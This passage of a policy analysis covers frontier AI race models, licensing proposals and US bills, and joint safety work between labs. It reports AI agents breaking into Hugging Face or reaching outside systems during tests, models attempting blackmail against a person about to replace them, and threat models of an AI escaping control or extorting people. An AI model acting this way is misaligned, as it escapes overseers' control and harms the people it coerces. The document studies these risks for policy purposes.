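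A safety breakthrough helps more reliably if companies are already building the most powerful AI they can afford, since they cannot trade the extra safety for performance. The model therefore implies, oddly, that small improvements in safety are most useful when companies care little about safety. If companies are already fairly careful, only large improvements are sure to help. Similarly, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), paying the more careful developers to be safer does not reliably promote safety if they are only slightly more careful than their rivals.

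Competitors in *Racing to the Precipice*, and in the model that adds luck, choose their safety level only once, although real developers can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises steadily. If either firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is intermediate, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. If it is high, restraint is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

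In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know how dangerous the technology is. A firm that underestimated the danger might keep racing when it ought to stop, and firms in a new industry could easily make this mistake. Hidden capabilities are harmful in the model because they let a firm build up a lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model have no chance to respond. Pacing agreements depend on each party seeing what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a case where the risk is high compared with profits and each firm would stop if and only if its rival stopped. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, both keep going in the hope that the other will give up first.

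These models have only two players, so they cannot directly compare three developers with six. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more relevant result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that dividing an industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed even when the industry's total resources stay fixed.

### More projects, more chances to fail

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race that ends when one team wins, so only one AI could ever cause a disaster. Forethought researchers Davidson and Hadshar compared one Western project with several, and a reader replied that they had overlooked the danger of repeated attempts. The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn containing safe and dangerous balls. More projects draw more balls, even if they are not racing, and a single dangerous one could be enough for a catastrophe.

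In the earlier example, five independent projects with a 5% risk each had a total risk of about 23%. To bring the total down to 5%, each project would have to reduce its own risk to about 1%. With only two projects, each would have to reduce it to about 2.5%. If racing instead raised each project's risk to 10%, the chance of at least one failure among the five would be 41%.

The calculation assumes independent failures, but the reader claimed only that they are "somewhat independent", and projects that use similar methods will share some flaws. If half of each project's 5% risk comes from a flaw they all share and half from its own mistakes, the total risk with five projects is about 14%, compared with 23% if failures were fully independent and 5% if the projects always failed together.

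Shared flaws also weaken the argument that several projects could protect each other. If one project's AI escapes control because of a mistake that every project made, the others will probably not have a safe AI to contain it. Pooling safety research might lower every project's risk but also make the projects' failures more alike. Pooling would usually be worthwhile if it lowered the risk substantially, but the gain would be smaller if the shared methods had an undiscovered flaw.

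Competing projects are unlikely to finish at the same time, so a later one could learn from an earlier one's near miss if the earlier developer admitted it. This would lower the risk of the later attempts, but only if the first failure is survivable.

The reader also assumes that one dangerous AI is enough to cause a disaster, because destroying humanity or taking control from it is easier than protecting it. The reader argues that humans die easily, that many would readily give in to threats against their families, and that attackers with modest resources often succeed. For example, assassins have killed 8% of American presidents in office. These examples concern attacks on individuals or small groups, and killing or controlling everyone is much harder. The reader partly concedes this, but thinks that extorting a small number of people might be enough to gain power.

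Davidson and Hadshar agreed that the argument was important, but replied that more projects also mean more attempts at finding a way to make AI safe. They were also more worried about a single misaligned AI with no rivals than about one in a world with powerful, well-behaved AI systems. Davidson added that one responsible developer might be enough to prevent disaster, whereas the reader had assumed that one bad developer would be enough to cause it. A responsible developer could share a reliable way to prevent misalignment, show by experiment that standard training produces dangerous AI, or develop commercially viable safety practices. The reader put the chance that each of these would meaningfully change the risk, if it happened, at 75%, 30% and 20% respectively.

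Davidson thought that the good apple matters more at current capabilities and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. He later became more worried about racing, but still thought that two projects were probably better than one, and that two were probably better than six. This fits the arithmetic fairly well, because a second project can provide a check on power while adding one chance of failure, whereas a sixth adds another chance of failure and much less of a check.

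They also disagreed about what counts as centralization. The reader counted rules strict enough to decide who trains which models and when. Davidson uses the word only for a single project that does all the initial training. On his definition, a central body could limit the number of draws from the urn by approving training runs while several companies continued to exist.

### The race to the top

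In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison with a game of chance. He argues that the probability of disaster is not fixed, because it depends on how carefully people build AI and how well societies govern it. He also argues that one careful company can make its rivals more careful by showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to get others to adopt them. He calls this the "Race to the Top", which is different from trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

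Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of one of its responsible practices. When a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can sometimes have the same effect, and competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

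Suppose we change the simplest version of the race model so that a company regains half the speed it loses by taking precautions, because recruits and customers reward them. With µ and e both set to 1, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero with two teams, and from 80% to 60% with five. The figure of one half is invented, but the example suggests that rewards for safety could remove the danger when there are few rivals and still leave much of it when there are many.

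Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, because a leading company can pull others upward more strongly but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite mistakes, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, which encourages other companies to join both races. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how safe the best practices are, and he considers even Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". He also cites Amodei's concession that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If Anthropic could improve its rivals' safety practices from second place, its strategy does not require it to be first.

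Amodei could reply that, on his account, a company in second place has less influence. But he would need to show that the extra influence reduces the risk by more than the extra speed increases it, and he estimates neither in his essay. The extra speed may also raise the risk sooner than the extra influence lowers it. Rivals can quickly see that a competitor has released a stronger model, but they may take much longer to copy its precautions, and they can copy only the visible parts.

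### How much evidence there is

The recruiting story comes from an executive who has an interest in the conclusion and gives no figures. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect exists and is usually good, but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care.

The embedded evaluators are better evidence of copying. Anthropic promised to give these outside testers access like an employee's, and OpenAI later made the same commitment. According to Mowshowitz, however, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Something similar may have happened earlier with written safety policies. The reader who debated Davidson and Hadshar saw clear pressure on companies to publish a policy but little pressure to make it a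 good one.

Customers seem to provide weaker pressure than recruits. The reader noted that several companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and that many people, including the reader, switched to them anyway because they were more capable. But OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people too much, so companies do respond to complaints about faults users can see.

Direct evidence for a race to the bottom comes mostly from simple games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' position in the race, their opponent's behavior and early momentum all influenced how safely they played. These findings came from exploratory analysis that was not preregistered, so they need replication. Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. The experiment also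 varied only the size of this risk and always included a rival, so it cannot show the effect of adding another.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game that allows more than two companies. A safe choice moves a company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half, but unsafe choices raise the chance that the company loses everything. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the players do not know when it will end. Researchers could use a game like this to compare two, three and six competitors, ideally in a version where a disaster ruins all of them.

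Historical evidence covers larger stakes, but historians cannot rerun a race with fewer competitors. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's comparison argued that centralizing slows a technology down, citing nuclear fusion, where many small projects in the 1960s gave way to a few enormous ones and progress slowed. Another replied that fusion needed better magnets, materials and electronics, and that the difficulty of fusion may have caused the centralization. If a merger did slow AI down, it would leave more time for safety research, although Davidson and Hadshar would rather choose what to delay than have bureaucracy slow everything.

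Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to their 40. The researchers chose cases that fit their model, so the cases illustrate it more than they test it. It is also hard to measure how much safety either side gave up.

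The missile race also shows that a government can race against a rival that is much weaker than it believes. The Manhattan Project did the same. It had no domestic competitor, but its scientists feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". A single Western AGI project could likewise act as though it were in a close race if its leaders overestimated China's progress.

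## Licensing a few frontier developers

A government that worries about too many AGI projects can restrict them without merging them. It can require a license for frontier development and grant licenses only to developers that meet its conditions.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that license conditions matter more than the number of companies. In its simplest version, with µ and enmity both at 1, cutting the field from five teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 50%. Requiring every team to keep a safety level of 0.9 lowers the risk to 10%, however many teams there are. But the licensing authority would have to distinguish a safety level of 0.9 from one of 0.5, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can do that for AI.

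### What makes a rule a license

A license is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. The authority that grants it can attach conditions and suspend it if the holder breaks them. People often call other rules licenses too. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, cites work by Guha and colleagues that treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools. The table adds two more rules that people confuse with licenses.

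| Rule | What the developer must do | When it may go ahead | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the authority what it is building | At once | Registering a company |
| Mandatory testing | Undergo tests and report the results | After the tests, whatever they show | A restaurant's hygiene score |
| Approval of each model | Show that one model is safe enough | Once the authority approves that model | A new medicine |
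| License | Show that the company meets a standard, and keep meeting it | For as long as it holds the license | A bank charter |
| Fixed cap | Obtain one of a set number of permits | Only if a permit is available | New York's taxi medallions |

A law can combine these. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, approves each aircraft design and separately licenses the airlines that fly it.

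Many AI proposals instead give the government a power to block, which lets a developer proceed unless the government objects, whereas a license requires the developer to wait for approval. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff or unsure what a test result means, because its delay stops the model under licensing but lets it through under a blocking power.

A license requirement does not by itself limit the number of developers. Few companies would hold a license if few could meet the conditions, or if the authority capped the number of licenses.

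### From the threshold to suspension

Markus Anderljung and his co-authors described an early version of AI licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They thought licensing could burden developers out of proportion to the risk from models at the time, but might become justified if models could severely threaten public safety. A deployment license would let a developer release a model widely after showing that the model met safety standards. They suggested adding a development license, which covers building the model, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its release.

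Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for a development license. During one of OpenAI's internal tests, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The model was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a deployment license would not have covered it.

Nobody knows how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, so most proposals base their thresholds on something easier to measure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic's framework would apply only to makers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts'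 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A revenue test alone would miss one of the more worrying cases, a rich laboratory that kept its best model to itself, but the research budget test would cover it.

License conditions could include protecting model weights, hiring people to attack the company's own defenses, reporting incidents promptly and keeping humans in charge of AI research. A development license would also need conditions on what the company does with a new model before selling it.

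Either government staff or private testers could inspect developers. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Private testers could expand faster, but they will have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. An authority could reduce this problem by assigning the testers itself.

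**Suspension.** The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute and other infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a developer that thought it was about to win the race might pay the fine. An order to the cloud companies to switch off the developer's chips would be harder for the developer to ignore.

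**Newcomers.** An authority can exempt developers below the threshold and license any applicant that meets its published standards. It also needs a deadline, because it could otherwise keep a newcomer out by never answering. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable by 30 days, and would let the developer release the model if the government missed the deadline. Automatic release protects newcomers from delay but could let through a dangerous model that the agency had no time to understand. Letting the applicant ask a court to order a decision would be safer.

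### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company had until then mostly supported transparency laws, because it was unclear what form the risks would take and poorly targeted rules could miss them. Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, with protections against political favoritism.

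His November essay extended this to five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block internal training and use as well as releases, through a defined administrative process.
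3. Companies would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Like a development license, the second principle covers models that never leave the company. But it licenses testers rather than developers, who could start a training run without permission and would have to stop only if the government objected.

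The speed limit might be a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, and compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

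If each model must help build its successor, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, even if the rest of the work took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. Anthropic probably waits less time than it wants the law to require because waiting alone would put it at a disadvantage. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days by itself could lose its whole lead.

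Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The rule also depends on deciding which models are "significantly" more capable, and a developer could try to avoid it with many small improvements. Another difficulty is distinguishing ordinary AI-assisted work from recursive self-improvement, which Jackson discusses in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*.

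Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts they would constrain companies much. He expects that a company could manipulate its risk report, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps a separate policy of its own. He agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to go further than federal law, and that complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

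Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than these essays. Under its draft bill, only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in the near future. Baker Botts says the bill would also override some state AI laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the November essay but says this is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and predicts that the company will keep opposing strong ones.

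### Where existing law stops

None of the main frontier AI laws makes a developer ask permission before it trains or releases a model.

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can tell it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the developer can launch a model without the Commission's approval, and the Act mostly does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

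US state laws focus on disclosure. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of frontier AI rules. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, rather than decide whether its next model should be built. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

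California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026 he published recommendations that would let the state set baseline safety standards, order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If California adopted all of them, it would have most of the powers of a licensing authority, but not the power to decide who may start developing frontier models.

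At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days, and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Practice may differ from the text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. If developers already wait for clearance that no statute requires, the United States has something like a licensing system, but without the standards, deadlines and appeals that would make it legitimate.

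### Bills in Congress in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of the proposals in the table.

| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Refuse the approval that every covered release needs | Approval of each model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit growth in capabilities | Testing and a blocking power |
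| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Testing and a blocking power |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Require changes before release, if it meets its deadline | Approval that can lapse |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No advance tester | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Emergency power |
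| National AI Charter Act (framework only) | Federal testing facilities | Refuse or decline to renew a company's charter | License |

Hashim and colleagues call the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a full licensing regime, although it requires permission for each model. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three most comprehensive bills. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight of development. The center could then, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Its sponsors describe it as a minimum standard that states may exceed, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs,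 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how hard these laws are to draft. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have covered that breach, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others and only to incidents outside structured testing.

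The only proposal to license companies in the full sense comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, who modeled it on the oversight of national banks. Congress would have to charter any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need renewal every ten years. Companies could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, or hold stakes in one another, which would probably break up many of the ties between today's developers and their suppliers. A congressional vote on each large company would give the decision a democratic basis but would also invite the favoritism that Amodei wants to prevent.

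Other bills stop well short of licensing or go beyond it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only track how far AI systems automate AI research, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for frontier safety rules but calls the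 scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Licensing in nuclear power and banking

American nuclear reactors have needed federal licenses since the 1950s, and their safety record is good. The worst accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, partly melted a reactor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the radiation released had no detectable effect on anyone's health. When the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, about 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and a study backed by the United Nations estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die from the radiation. One reason for the difference was that American licenses required a strong containment building, which Chernobyl lacked.

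New entry nearly stopped, however. The Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, and the two Georgia reactors it approved in 2012 cost more than $30 billion. Licensing was only part of the cause, since utilities had begun canceling orders before Three Mile Island as growth in electricity demand slowed. Ownership also became more concentrated. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that 101 utilities owned at least part of a reactor in 1991 and 87 in 1999, when the largest 12 held 54% of capacity. Much of that consolidation followed the deregulation of electricity markets.

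Banking provides weaker evidence that licenses make an industry safe. The United States has chartered national banks since 1863, yet about 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Only nine failed in 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance, which removed much of the reason for panicked withdrawals. More than 1,600 insured banks failed or needed help between 1980 and 1994, and another 465 failed between 2008 and 2012. Regulators could inspect chartered banks and close them, but chartering did not enable them to predict which loans would go bad.

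The number of insured banks and savings institutions fell from about 18,000 in the mid-1980s to about 4,500 in 2024, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Charters had coexisted with thousands of banks for more than a century, and much of the fall came from mergers after states and Congress relaxed limits on branches. New banks also became rare. Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich counted more than 100 new banks a year between 1990 and 2008 and only seven in total over the next five years. They estimated that at least three-quarters of the drop in new banks would have happened without regulatory changes, because of low interest rates and a weak economy.

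Licensing therefore seems to improve safety when regulators know what to demand, and its effect on concentration depends heavily on the industry's costs. Frontier AI's costs are more like nuclear power's than banking's, but its regulators know less about failure than bank examiners do and have no equivalent of the containment building. Both older industries survived their worst failures and learned from them, which might not be possible if an AI escaped human control.

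### Do licenses protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation for frontier laboratories with large legal teams lets these incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say that tying coverage to substantial spending on AI research lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. This works for start-ups that adapt existing models, but it does less for a company about to become the fourth or fifth frontier developer, the competitor incumbents would most like to keep out. Suppose a license costs $50 million a year in staff, testing and delay. That would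 be about 0.3% of what Anthropic currently spends on compute and infrastructure, but 5% of the budget of a developer that has just crossed a $1 billion threshold. Fees and duties that rise with scale would reduce the difference.

Thresholds based on risk would let an authority exempt a large but harmless model and cover a small but dangerous one. They would also give officials more discretion, and established companies are better than new ones at arguing with officials. A workable compromise would use spending or compute to decide which developers the authority examines, and measured capabilities to decide what it requires of them.

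Open entry helps less if the license conditions exclude a whole kind of developer. A company that publishes its model weights cannot shut the model down once other people have copied it. A license that requires a working off switch would therefore stop developers from publishing the weights of frontier models, even if it charged nothing. This might be justified for the most dangerous models, but it would remove some of the strongest competition closed developers face.

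Anthropic's behavior only partly fits the charge. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would ask for expensive rules and use its influence to get them passed. Anthropic does ask for demanding rules in its essays, but its draft bill would make it very hard to block a model. Incumbents can also capture a regulator by keeping it weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that case-by-case review would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." If they are right, a license that excluded nobody could still do harm by reassuring people who might otherwise demand a halt.

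### A verdict on licensing

Licensing looks better than open competition by the survival standard if it covers training and internal use. It can make every domestic developer take the same precautions, so none of them falls behind the others by being careful. One authority can halt all of them at the critical time, require better protection of model weights, and refuse to allow the riskiest training runs. The main weakness of licensing is the quality of the tests. It also doesn't bind foreign developers, so it would do little about a reckless project in China, and leaders who fear such a project could be reluctant to suspend any domestic developer.

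A fixed cap on the number of licenses adds little to a licensing system. It would make inspection easier and reduce the number of dangerous attempts, but regulators could reduce those attempts more directly by refusing risky training runs. A cap would also make each license more valuable, and license holders would lobby to keep the number low.

By the legitimacy standard, a license created by statute does well on lawful authority. It also does well on contestation if applicants can appeal and the legislature can change the law. Licensing preserves several independent developers that could resist a seizure of power, but a government that controlled all their licenses could threaten each of them. This is a good reason to require published standards and let a court make the final decision on long suspensions, while allowing short emergency halts without court approval. Access depends on how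 the licensing authority treats published weights. People in other countries would bear much of the risk but have no say in which companies receive a license.

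## Joint safety research by competing laboratories

Licensing depends on good tests, and many of the people who could write better ones work for the frontier developers. Those companies could develop the tests together while still competing to build and sell models. This would be pre-competitive research, which rivals share because none of them would benefit from keeping the results secret. Carmakers, for example, can jointly study how the human body moves in a crash and still sell different cars. AI safety research is harder to separate from competition, because some safety results also help a company build a better product.

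### Which safety work rivals can share

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists ways for laboratories to cooperate, from testing each other's models to pooling compute for safety work. He argues that joint testing would catch problems that a single laboratory misses because of its own blind spots. The table sorts five kinds of safety work by how easily competitors can share them.

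| Kind of work | What a developer would share | Why rivals might share it | Why they might not | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat information | Signs of an attack, such as a new trick for getting past safeguards | The same attackers will probably try every company | The details could help other attackers | Very good |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and how the company fixed it | Others can avoid the same mistake | Embarrassment, lawsuits and investigations | Good |
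| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities or behavior | A common test makes models comparable | Results show rivals how capable a model is | Good |
| Interpretability | Methods for seeing what happens inside a model | The problem is hard, and nobody sells the answer | Insights may also lead to better models | Mixed |
| Training methods | Ways of making models honest or obedient | They reduce the risk from every model that uses them | They also make models easier to sell | Poor |

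In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reported that Claude models had also reached outside systems during tests, according to Business Standard. A private warning from whichever company noticed the problem first might have led the other to check its own tests sooner.

Training methods are the hardest kind of safety research to share. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. Some of them hoped it would help AI pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and the commercial race sped up. The method also made models more helpful and less offensive, so it improved both safety and the product.

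### Free riding and dual-use results

Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and is worth $40 million to each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, each pays $20 million and gains $20 million. A developer that expects the others to go ahead anyway would rather pay nothing and read the results. If two drop out, the other three pay about $33 million each, which is still worthwhile. If a third drops out, the remaining two would have to pay $50 million each for something worth $40 million to each of them, so the project does not go ahead.

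An ordinary research consortium prevents this free riding by sharing its results only with paying members. A safety consortium that did the same would withhold safety methods from outsiders who might cause a disaster. A company that fears a rival's mistakes has good reason to give that rival a safety method even if the rival paid nothing. It would therefore be better to fund the research in advance, through dues that rise with company size or through a government grant, and then publish the results.

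Publishing is riskier if a result also raises capability, because it can help a lab that is behind catch up. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. With public capabilities and an enmity of 1, a shared training method that cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the risk of disaster from 70% to 80%. The method would have to remove more than an eighth of the 80% risk to make disaster less likely overall. Some methods might easily do so, but before publishing, researchers would have to estimate how much a method improves safety and how much it shrinks the lead, and they are not good at estimating either.

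### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for cooperation on frontier safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research, began with a little over $10 million, as much as Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every five hours in the first half of 2026.

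In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and dangerous capabilities. This is the kind of joint work that suits rivals best, but Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works, so outsiders cannot tell whether a warning from one company has ever changed what another did. He thinks an intermediary like the Forum is useful for agreeing on common principles and exchanging some information, while direct ties between laboratories would allow binding commitments and closer technical work.

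### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat easier to trick into breaking their rules than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to tempt models into making things up, the Claude models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often and gave more wrong answers. Neither pattern is clearly safer, because a model that rarely answers is accurate but not very useful.

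Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users do harm. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or go along with their mistaken beliefs. In artificial scenarios that gave a model a strong reason and an easy opportunity, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the person about to replace them.

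The blackmail result is probably the most important because it suggests that two rival laboratories produced the same flaw. Neither could have learned this by testing only its own models. The exercise also led each company to publish unflattering facts about itself. Anthropic, for example, reported that a competitor's model did better than its own.

The exercise had limits that a regular program would need to fix. Each company used tests it had built with its own models in mind, which makes the scores hard to compare. The companies tested models that were already public, so the tests could not have prevented the release of a dangerous one. OpenAI launched GPT-5 almost three weeks before the results appeared, so its customers were already moving to a model that Anthropic had not tested.

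Commercial rivalry also hindered the collaboration. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. It promised to keep access open for safety testing, but a company can withdraw such a promise at any time, and would be most tempted to do so when it wanted to hide problems with its newest model.

### Project Glasswing

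In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair security flaws in software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding these flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

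Glasswing's members share the use of a model, but Anthropic keeps the research that produced it. Members also exchange technical information and good practices, though OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, was not among the launch partners. Glasswing works because its members all depend on the same software, so a repair by one protects the others, as well as people outside the group once they install the repaired version.

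Access to the model is restricted because a tool that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. But exclusive access to a model far ahead of any public one also gives members a commercial advantage. AI Central cites an argument that the arrangement could break competition law, and notes that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access. The risk seems real in this case, but Anthropic alone decided who would be protected first. An independent panel could choose the members instead, and include hospitals and public utilities that cannot offer Anthropic much in return.

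### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He wanted it to have US government backing and to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing such a body before Amodei called for coordination in an essay on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

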